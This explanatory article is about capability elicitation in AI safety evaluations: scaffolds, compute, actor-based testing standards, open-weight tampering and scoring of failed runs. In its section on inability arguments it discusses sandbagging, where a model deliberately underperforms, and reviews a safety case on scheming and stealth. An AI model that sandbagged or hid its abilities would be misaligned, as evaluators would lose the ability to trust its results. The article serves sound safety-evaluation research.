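# Capability elicitation: how much more existing AI methods can deliver, and whether dangerous gains are caught in time

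## Why one model can have many levels of ability

Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance a trained AI model can give on a task. This is necessary because a model has no single level of ability. It may fail when given a bare question but succeed with a better prompt, a calculator, more time or another attempt, even though the model itself has not changed. Testers who stop too early record a result below what the model can do, an error called under-elicitation.

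*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques. Testers prompt the model to break a task down, connect it to a command line or the internet, generate many answers and keep the best one, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. These techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Researchers call this measure compute-equivalent gain.

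### From training to agent

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The first and most expensive stage of training is pre-training. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant.

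Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. Many recent models have also learned through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. The system without written reasoning answers "a sugar cube", while the one with it considers a pencil and a candle before choosing a coffee bean.

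Researchers disagree about whether post-training adds ability or uncovers it, and the answer affects how much untapped ability a tester could find. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, compares post-training to a Formula 1 season. A team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then keeps improving the aerodynamics and other parts of the same car, and may gain more during the season than it does from a new chassis. On this view, the base model already has most of the ability.

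In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made a small base model, Olmo-3-7B, begin every answer with the same two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The two tokens contain no instruction or hint, but "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of the model's training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, accuracy on answers that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. A tester would not think to try "Chicken" by hand, but the researchers also built an automatic search that finds good openings without an answer key.

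*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the original model was given 64 tries at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. Longer training did add a modest amount of real reasoning ability.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers probably the best way to reconcile such findings, which is to ask whether the base model ever produces a complete correct solution, and whether it can carry out each step when given the steps one at a time. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training only has to make them frequent. If it can do every step but never produces a complete solution, training may or may not get it to combine them. In Qu's experiments on small models, some that performed every step reliably still failed to improve, because they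 never produced a full solution for the training to reward. Modest supervised practice at combining the steps made substantial gains possible. If the model can't do the steps themselves, it has to be taught them. All of these cases can appear as the same failure on a test, though in the first the model may need only a few more samples to succeed, and in the last it may need a good deal of new training.

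On its own, a model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the program around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work over many steps. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as to run a command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits a result or uses up its token budget, the maximum number of tokens it may read or write. A model working this way is called an agent. Whoever builds the scaffold decides what information the model receives, what happens after an error and when an attempt ends, so two competent teams can test the same model and publish very different scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't specify the elicitation setup is only a claim about a testing configuration.

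### One multiplication, asked several ways

Multiplication is a small example of how a prompt can change a model's performance. In *Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters gave a model three multiplication problems, and it got one right. For 378 times 64, it answered 24,072 instead of 24,192. The experimenters then added a method to the prompt: a few small skills, such as multiplying two single digits, and one worked example that combines them into a full multiplication. With the same weights, the model got all three problems right.

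Letting a model write out its reasoning can also improve its performance. Most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing intermediate steps, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), but even frontier models fail at five-digit ones unless they can write out their steps. Writing these steps uses test-time compute, the computation a model performs while working on a task.

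A model's measured ability also depends on how many attempts it gets. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports results for R1-14B, a mid-sized model, on six-digit multiplication in base 7. The model solved 14% of the problems on its first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. Someone still has to pick the right answer out of the 32, which is easy in arithmetic but can be very hard in other tasks. Giving the model a Python interpreter removes the need to pick, because the model can get the exact product by writing a line or two of code.

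Two testers can honestly report scores of 14% and 84% for R1-14B on this kind of multiplication, even though both tested the same weights.

### Gains from outside the model

In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call such additions "non-model gains", meaning improvements that do not come from a better base model, and sort them by what someone adds.

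Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model answers a question. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers used a technique that repeatedly merges a pool of candidate solutions into better ones.

Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues credit it as the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The line between systems gain and ordinary post-training is blurry, because the developer's standard fine-tuning counts as post-training instead.

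Asset gain comes from restricted data, expertise or equipment that the developer and its testers lack. A government might combine a model with its private stock of undisclosed software flaws, or with classified protocols for turning a pathogen into a weapon. These examples are hypothetical. Asset gain has the least evidence of the categories Goemans and colleagues describe, and they concede that secrecy makes its size very hard to estimate.

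They also expect future gains from embodiment (models that control robots), continual learning (models whose weights keep changing during use) and diffusion (effects that emerge only when very large numbers of AI systems interact).

In practice, one system can combine several kinds of gains. An agent that hunts for software flaws, for example, needs tools to read the code and a lot of compute to try one exploit after another. Inference and systems gains make risk harder to control because they are cheaper than building a new model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it, and regulators know who they are. A good scaffold takes skill and some computing power, and anyone can copy it once its builder publishes the method. Goemans and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at the model alone will become somewhat less effective.

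### Thresholds, and the cost of guessing low

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how far a model could carry out, or help someone carry out, a seriously harmful act, such as a cyberattack or the production of a biological weapon. Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their own policy or the law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes one way to set the threshold, which is to identify the specific levels of ability that would present an unacceptable risk.

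Testers can seldom measure a harmful act directly. Nobody will let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with an AI model's help, for example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that evaluators instead use proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen, and infer from the results how much the model could help with the real act.

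Suppose a test understates a model's ability by twenty points. If the test is a product benchmark, the developer loses some sales, and customers may later get better results by finding a better setup. The error is more serious when the test decides whether the model needs safeguards, because the developer releases the model without them and the person who finds the better setup may be an attacker. If the developer has published the model's weights, so that anyone can run and modify it (an open-weight model), it cannot recall them. Overestimating a model's ability leads to needless safeguards and delay, but the developer can remove the safeguards later.

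Evaluations also tend to underestimate a model's ability, because a success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure proves only that it did not do so under those conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. The paper gives an example that is now old but still among the clearest. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error that attackers can use to take over a program. When Google's Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer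 with a threshold of 50% would have judged the model far below it under the first setup and well above it under the second.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests but less well in messy real work. An average user may get less out of a model than expected from its test scores, while a determined specialist may get more out of the same model.

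*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper arguing for dangerous capability evaluations, warned of capability overhang (abilities that a model has but researchers have not noticed) and of developers releasing risky models because they trust their evaluations too much. Anyone who runs or reviews such an evaluation therefore faces the questions of how much more someone could draw out of the model after testing ends, and whether those gains could carry it past a threshold before anybody measures them.

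### Does the base model still set the limit?

Scaffolds and extra compute may only help a base model reach a limit that pre-training has fixed, which is a serious objection to the concern about these additions. Goemans and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument, and they acknowledge that Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier.

Coding results support the objection. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Changing the scaffold mattered much less for the strong models. Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% in three different scaffolds, while the older GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. This could mean that scaffolds matter less as models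 improve.

Other measurements do not support that. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% in a scaffold for software work to 34% in a general-purpose one, a wider gap than the spread between models within either scaffold. Part of that gap must come from a poor fit between the general-purpose scaffold and the tasks, so it is better evidence of how much a careless test can understate a model's ability than of how much a clever one can raise its performance. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison of five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, showed the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, contrary to Starace's advance prediction that more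 capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The gap was 28 points, or 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which makes the comparison somewhat harder to interpret.

How much the additions help depends on the base model, and extra compute shows this most clearly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 100 million tokens for a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested on this task, stopped improving well before the token limit, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. On a set of very hard maths problems, the two oldest models also levelled off early, while most later ones kept gaining. The limit was starker in the multiplication experiments, where R1-1.5B, a much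 smaller relative of R1-14B, solved none of its seven-digit base-7 problems in 32 attempts.

The objection is right that the base model limits what an addition can achieve. But McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that additions matter more as base models improve, because a stronger model can make use of a budget that would be wasted on a weaker one.

Goemans and colleagues answer the objection differently. They accept that frontier models may remain the most capable, but argue that cheap additions to widely available models let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable system gets no better. They want to complement controls on models, not replace them. Their reply is sound, but it shifts the argument from how high capability can rise to how many people can reach a dangerous level, and it doesn't measure how much a weak model can improve. It does imply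 that the danger of a given model depends on who holds it and on the skill, money and time they are ready to put in.

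## Deciding whose effort the test must match

Evaluators first have to choose between two standards for how hard to try. Under a ceiling standard, they look for the most anyone could ever get the model to do. Under an actor standard, they look for what a person or group with a given amount of skill, money and time could get it to do.

Under the ceiling standard, testers don't have to guess who will misuse the model. The standard also suits the risk that a model causes harm on its own, because there is no human misuser whose budget would limit the effort. For that risk, testers have to get close to the model's true limit, as Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024).

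Nobody knows how to find the absolute limit of what a model can do. Testers pay for each extra token and scaffold they try, and stronger models can make use of larger budgets, so the search tends to grow with each generation. Someone may also invent a better technique soon after the test ends. Goemans and colleagues call the absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target" and describe developers turning instead to an actor standard, which is based on what particular actors could get the model to do.

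An actor standard is easier to meet, because testers can compare their own skill, labour and computing power with those of the people they stand in for. A dozen full-time specialists will usually get more out of a model than one amateur. But the result depends on how accurately the actor is described, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee everything that later users will get out of a model.

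*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, also matches the elicitation effort to the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated. For the most sophisticated attackers, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no known approach would predictably bring a large gain. That is the best anyone can do at the time of the test, but the result may still be well below what the model can do.

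### Describing the actor

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an actor by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, time and money. Each has four or five tiers. The time tiers run from less than a day to more than six months, and the money tiers from under $1,000 to over $10 million. The money tiers are based on what real attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's money and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. Past spending is a rough guide to what someone would pay for AI help, but it is more useful than a label such as "well funded".

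Testers should assess the attributes separately because an actor can be strong in some and weak in others. If they gave each actor a single rating, such as "moderately capable", they might run the same test for actors who need different kinds of help. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate with months to spare and access to a university laboratory, but less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. This person already knows the biology and mainly needs help with planning, so testers should set long planning tasks and recruit participants with doctoral training. Another example is a gang of five criminals who are good with AI tools and have at least $50,000, but know little about their target and want to finish within a week. For them, testers should measure how well the model fills gaps in knowledge.

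In a survey of twelve developers, Zhang found that company policies often give only such labels. But outside raters have begun to grade the policies on this point, for example in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### One model, three actors

Suppose a model can write code, use tools and answer questions about biology. Zhang recommends matching the elicitation methods to the actor's technical skill and writing down the match before testing starts. For three very different actors, that could look like this:

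| Actor | Resources | What the test must include |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a chat window | A subscription, under $1,000, a few weeks, no relevant training | Careful prompts, published jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), long conversations, the product's built-in tools, switching between several models, and a trial with real novices |
| Skilled group with a modest computing budget | Engineering ability, $50,000 to $1 million, a few weeks | All of the above, plus custom scaffolds and tools, many attempts with a way of choosing between them, a token budget the group could afford, and fine-tuning on public data if the group could get the weights or a fine-tuning service |
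| State with restricted data | Over $10 million, years, its own experts, secret data | All of the above, plus large-scale fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, months of work on scaffolds, specialised equipment, and the restricted data or a close substitute |

Trials with real people matter when judging what novices could do, because the model's own best score can be misleading. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several frontier models and up to 13 hours for computer-based biology problems. These novices were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so testing only the models would have overstated what these novices could achieve.

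Recruiting suitable novices takes substantial work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for its non-experts. The study invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

For the skilled group, the main danger is testing with too small a budget. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, cost $3 per million output tokens in April 2026, according to Zhang. At that price, $50,000 buys more than 16 billion tokens, over 160 times what McFadyen and colleagues allowed for one attempt at their simulated network attack. The group can also build an agent that does more than any member could by chatting with the model, which is why *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls for automated tests alongside trials with people.

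A state is the hardest actor to imitate because testers lack its data. Fine-tuning on better examples can give better results, so a tester's own fine-tuning run may underestimate what a state could achieve. Developers can work with national security agencies, but Goemans and colleagues warn that findings from one restricted asset may not carry over to others. Without such help, testers have to leave a safety margin.

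A state needs less from the model, though. Experts are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than basic competence, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Testers should therefore measure how much faster people who already know the field can work with the model, and how much more they can do.

### How access changes the standard

When outsiders can use a model only through an interface, the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and add safeguards later. Outsiders can write prompts and build scaffolds, but they cannot change the weights unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Testers can work with a version that has no safety training and fine-tune it freely. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this unequal access could justify claiming that testers drew out more capability than a misuser could. The developer can also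 repeat the test when somebody publishes a better elicitation technique.

If someone could steal the weights, the test must cover everything a thief could do with them, including removing the safeguards. The developer's security determines how capable a thief the test should assume. If only a leading state agency could break in, the state's row in the table applies. If security is weaker, the skilled group could break in too. A thief might also publish the weights, which would make the model effectively open-weight.

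An open-weight release makes the model available to everyone at once, and the actors can help each other. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A novice may then be using a skilled group's work, so matching the test to the novice's row in the table is no longer enough.

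Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should test for the most capability a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. They also want a lower capability threshold for open-weight models, as released, than for closed ones. These demands partly overlap, because a developer that has tested a maliciously fine-tuned version has already counted much of the gain from tampering. It then needs the lower threshold mainly to account for missing safeguards and techniques it could not test.

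OpenAI ran such a test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that testers should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for dangerous biology and cyber tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the model improved, especially in biology, but on average performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. It also stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold in both areas. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there was no other known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

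OpenAI used its own training system, so few outsiders could have done much better at the time. But people who have copies of an open-weight model can apply later methods to it, and no team of testers can match what the whole research community will develop over several years. For these models, the actor standard therefore moves back towards the ceiling standard, and the developer has to forecast what it can't test.

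### What a failed test has to assume

A developer makes an inability argument when it claims that a model is safe because it cannot do a harmful task. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes this from the argument that a model reliably refuses. Testers therefore need a version of the model without safeguards, or they may mistake refusal for inability.

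When a model fails a proxy task, testers infer that it cannot cause the real harm. This inference holds only if several assumptions are true.

When a model fails a proxy task, this shows that it can't help cause the real harm only if the testers have thought of every important route to that harm and anyone capable of the harm could do the task. A model that can't find new software flaws might still help an attacker break into a system by writing a convincing email to an employee.

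The testers must also have been at least as skilled at elicitation as the actor and had tools at least as good. This comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. For example, a new public scaffold helps both attackers and testers, but testers benefit only if they rerun the test.

Finally, the model must have performed as well as it could. It might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also avoid harmful tasks even after training meant to make it comply with everything, or copy how a mediocre human would do the job. Prompting a version trained to comply should deal with a general tendency to hold back, because that tendency would show up during the training. But this method could miss a model that holds back only on a few important tasks.

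Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself is a stronger check, but it works only if the model also holds back on the training examples, the training rewards better performance, and the training changes the behaviour. A set of ten examples may not include the one kind of task on which the model underperforms. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations may also teach the model a weaker method than one it could have found for itself. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recognises this problem and adds that fine-tuning may fail to carry over to new cases. It considers sandbagging less relevant to human misuse.

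Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, given enough expert help, though this is harder when the misuser is a well-resourced state. They see no current way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which may find routes no human would think of. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

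Outside reviewers have found such gaps in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to scheme against its developer. DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and gave no reason why they would be enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists a related objection to an inability argument as unresolved and serious: tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth that the tested model lacked.

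A trial with people also needs enough participants to detect a real benefit. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's own model with Kimi K3 as an aid to novices planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial was small, had a notable outlier and produced no statistically significant result. The report nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because one this small could easily miss a real benefit.

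### How a test overestimates

Some tests make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the questions are online, the model may have seen the answers in training and remember them without being able to work them out. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats the questions' origin as something readers must know before taking a score as evidence of ability. People can find the answers online too. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants came across questions from two of the tests posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of those tests.

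Multiple-choice tests also reward guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models shown only the answer choices from a widely used set of questions on hazardous biology scored about 50%, when chance would give 25%. One of them was Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends before the test came out, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score.

Not all of this is cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose answer choices are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which shows nothing, or because it has inferred from the choices that the question is about recycling, which takes some knowledge.

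An accurate test score may not measure the harm it is cited for. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, notes that spotting errors researchers have planted in a published laboratory protocol is different from helping someone work out why an experiment failed. By mid-2025, the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to carry out harmless tasks that mimic the steps of making a virus. Of those with access to models from that period, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

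So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Still, the written test would have suggested a much larger effect.

The laboratory result is also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. The participants therefore failed only partly because they lacked hands-on skill, and Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Models from 2026 give better advice, so a developer who cites the 2025 trial as evidence that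 a current model is safe would be relying on mistakes that the current model may no longer make.

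## Finding better prompts, tools and scaffolds

Once testers know whose effort they have to match, they usually start with the easiest improvements, which are better instructions, tools and scaffolds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for this work in 2024, but called them reasoned guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them. AISI followed in 2025 with a checklist for its own teams. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, is the newest official guidance and builds on AISI's protocol.

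### The procedure

Testers begin with a basic setup that gives the model a fair chance. METR asks for a model trained to follow instructions and use tools. The scaffold should at least let it reason in writing, run commands and handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). If the model is worse than its predecessors at something basic, such as formatting tool calls correctly, the setup probably needs work. AISI calls for a pilot study and a baseline score, so testers can measure how much each later change adds.

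Testers also need to check that the service they use runs the model as intended. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the same open-weight models scored differently on the same science questions depending on which company hosted them. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. One never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings performed alike. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one. NAAIMES therefore advises comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores.

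Testers next improve the setup on a development set, a group of practice tasks. They run the agent, look for the most important causes of failure, change a prompt or tool, and run it again. They record what they changed and why, including changes that didn't help. METR lets them stop after fixing every trivial problem, provided they have also either dealt with all the major kinds of failure, or fixed the five biggest causes and found that new ones keep appearing.

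Testers then run the agent on a test set they did not use for tuning. NAAIMES suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though the right split depends on how many tasks there are. Testers should not look at the final tasks while tuning.

A scaffold that helps on one task may not help on a similar one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special scaffold and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% with or without it. Someone who tuned and tested the scaffold on the first game alone would have concluded that the model could play almost perfectly.

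After the test, someone reads the transcript of every run that scored below full marks and writes down why. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate can't show whether a software bug made a task impossible, or whether the agent would have solved it with a little more engineering. When there are too many transcripts to read, another model can scan them, but people should check a sample of its judgements.

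Finally, the testers write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe any safety margin they used is large enough. In METR's wider evaluation protocol, the standard is whether another team could rapidly and predictably do better on the test. Testers don't have to prove that no better method exists, and METR accepts that a team trying a hundred strategies might find a large gain within a week.

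### Three kinds of failure

An agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. METR sorts failures into spurious, real and tradeoff failures, and treats each type differently when scoring.

A spurious failure has a small fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, the model might refuse on ethical grounds, or wait for a user's approval when there is no user. The scaffold might cut off the end of the instructions. When such a failure appears in the test, the testers can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. A failure in the model's behaviour should count as spurious only if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction.

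A real failure is one with no obvious fix, such as when the agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept or forgets something it learned earlier. Testers make an honest attempt to fix such failures on the development set, but any that appear in the test count against the score. The term "real" is slightly misleading, because a much better scaffold might still fix some of them.

A tradeoff failure is easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix could hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help here but cause mistakes on other tasks. Testers can either treat such failures as spurious, or try to fix them on the development set and count whatever remains as real. They have to choose before they see the test results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever rule gives the score they want.

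In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scoring code rejected a few correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. In other runs, GPT-5 ended its work with a short report that offered further help to a user who didn't exist.

### Scoring forty failed runs

Suppose an agent tries 100 test tasks once each and fails 40, and the developer's capability threshold is 70%. The raw score of 60% looks safe. A tester reads the failed runs and sorts them:

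| What happened | Runs | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 7 | Spurious |
| The agent submitted early with most of its tokens left | 5 | Spurious |
| The scoring code rejected a correct answer | 4 | Spurious |
| The agent ran out of tokens while double-checking | 8 | Tradeoff |
| The model misunderstood a technical point | 10 | Real |
| The agent lost track of earlier results | 6 | Real |

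The quickest correction is to count all 16 spurious failures as successes, which raises the score to 76%. That is probably too generous, since some of those runs would have failed later for another reason. It is more accurate to credit the four correct answers, fix the other two problems and rerun those 12 tasks. If five of them now succeed, the score is 69%. If the testers had decided in advance to treat excessive checking as spurious too, counting those eight runs as successes would raise the score to 77% with the reruns, or 84% with the quick method.

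Even the lowest corrected score doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. With 100 tasks, a result of 69% has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%. Under METR's protocol, testers in this position should either repeat the tasks until the whole interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above it.

Sorting failures also gives testers room to cheat. METR says testers' choices about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score. Testers may discard a success only with specific evidence, such as a clear bug or signs that the model memorised the answer.

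CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from the paper's code and data, went through a similar correction in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that some of the remaining failures came from grading errors, which the researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out to the benchmark team. The team checked the model's answers to eight affected tasks by hand, marked them all correct, and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online. The score rose to 95%. The grading errors had been much less apparent when the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to run into them.

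### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much this kind of work could improve OpenAI's GPT-4. It gave a series of agents 195 fairly easy tasks, including coding, repairing servers and answering questions using the web. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold with a command line and Python. After OpenAI's post-training, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This second model was trained on almost 9,000 human ratings. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant, and each of the two scores had an uncertainty of about six points either way.

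METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to dramatically improve a model once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, performed noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

The experiment may have overstated some gains and understated others. METR chose the tasks partly because agents like these could do some of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure is probably too low. On the other hand, the tasks weren't especially dangerous, and OpenAI's training may have left more room for improvement on dangerous ones. METR also had limited access for fine-tuning, skipped several obvious techniques, and expected that substantial gains were still possible.

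### How much scaffolds change current scores

More recent measurements range from almost no effect to a tripled score. Some of the smallest effects come from comparing general-purpose scaffolds that all work reasonably well. METR compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It measured time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, nearly a tie. For GPT-5, Codex won in only 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR suggests that these products may do less well in its tests because people normally use them interactively and check the work along the way.

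*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, found that for seven of nine models, scores varied by at most 2.3 points across scaffolds, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models in four scaffolds on many benchmarks and found that the range of scores between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds.

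Other tests show moderate effects. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models on business tasks in five scaffolds. The typical gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Changing the prompt and sampling settings had much less effect on a simple question-and-answer test, where one model's score ranged from 74% to 80%, within the normal variation for a test that short.

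These results differ partly because some studies include both weak and strong models, which makes the choice of model look more important. Assessors of frontier models usually work with models much closer in ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a leaderboard where the top six models were within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. On a related benchmark, Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher when moved to its developer's own scaffold. When models are this close, the choice of scaffold can affect scores more than the choice of model.

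*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimated each model's ability on terminal tasks from its results in various scaffolds, then compared the estimates with the models' performance in one standard scaffold. The correlation was 0.95, so models tend to rank similarly across scaffolds. But whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends on its actual score, and a scaffold that lowered every model's score by ten points would leave the correlation unchanged.

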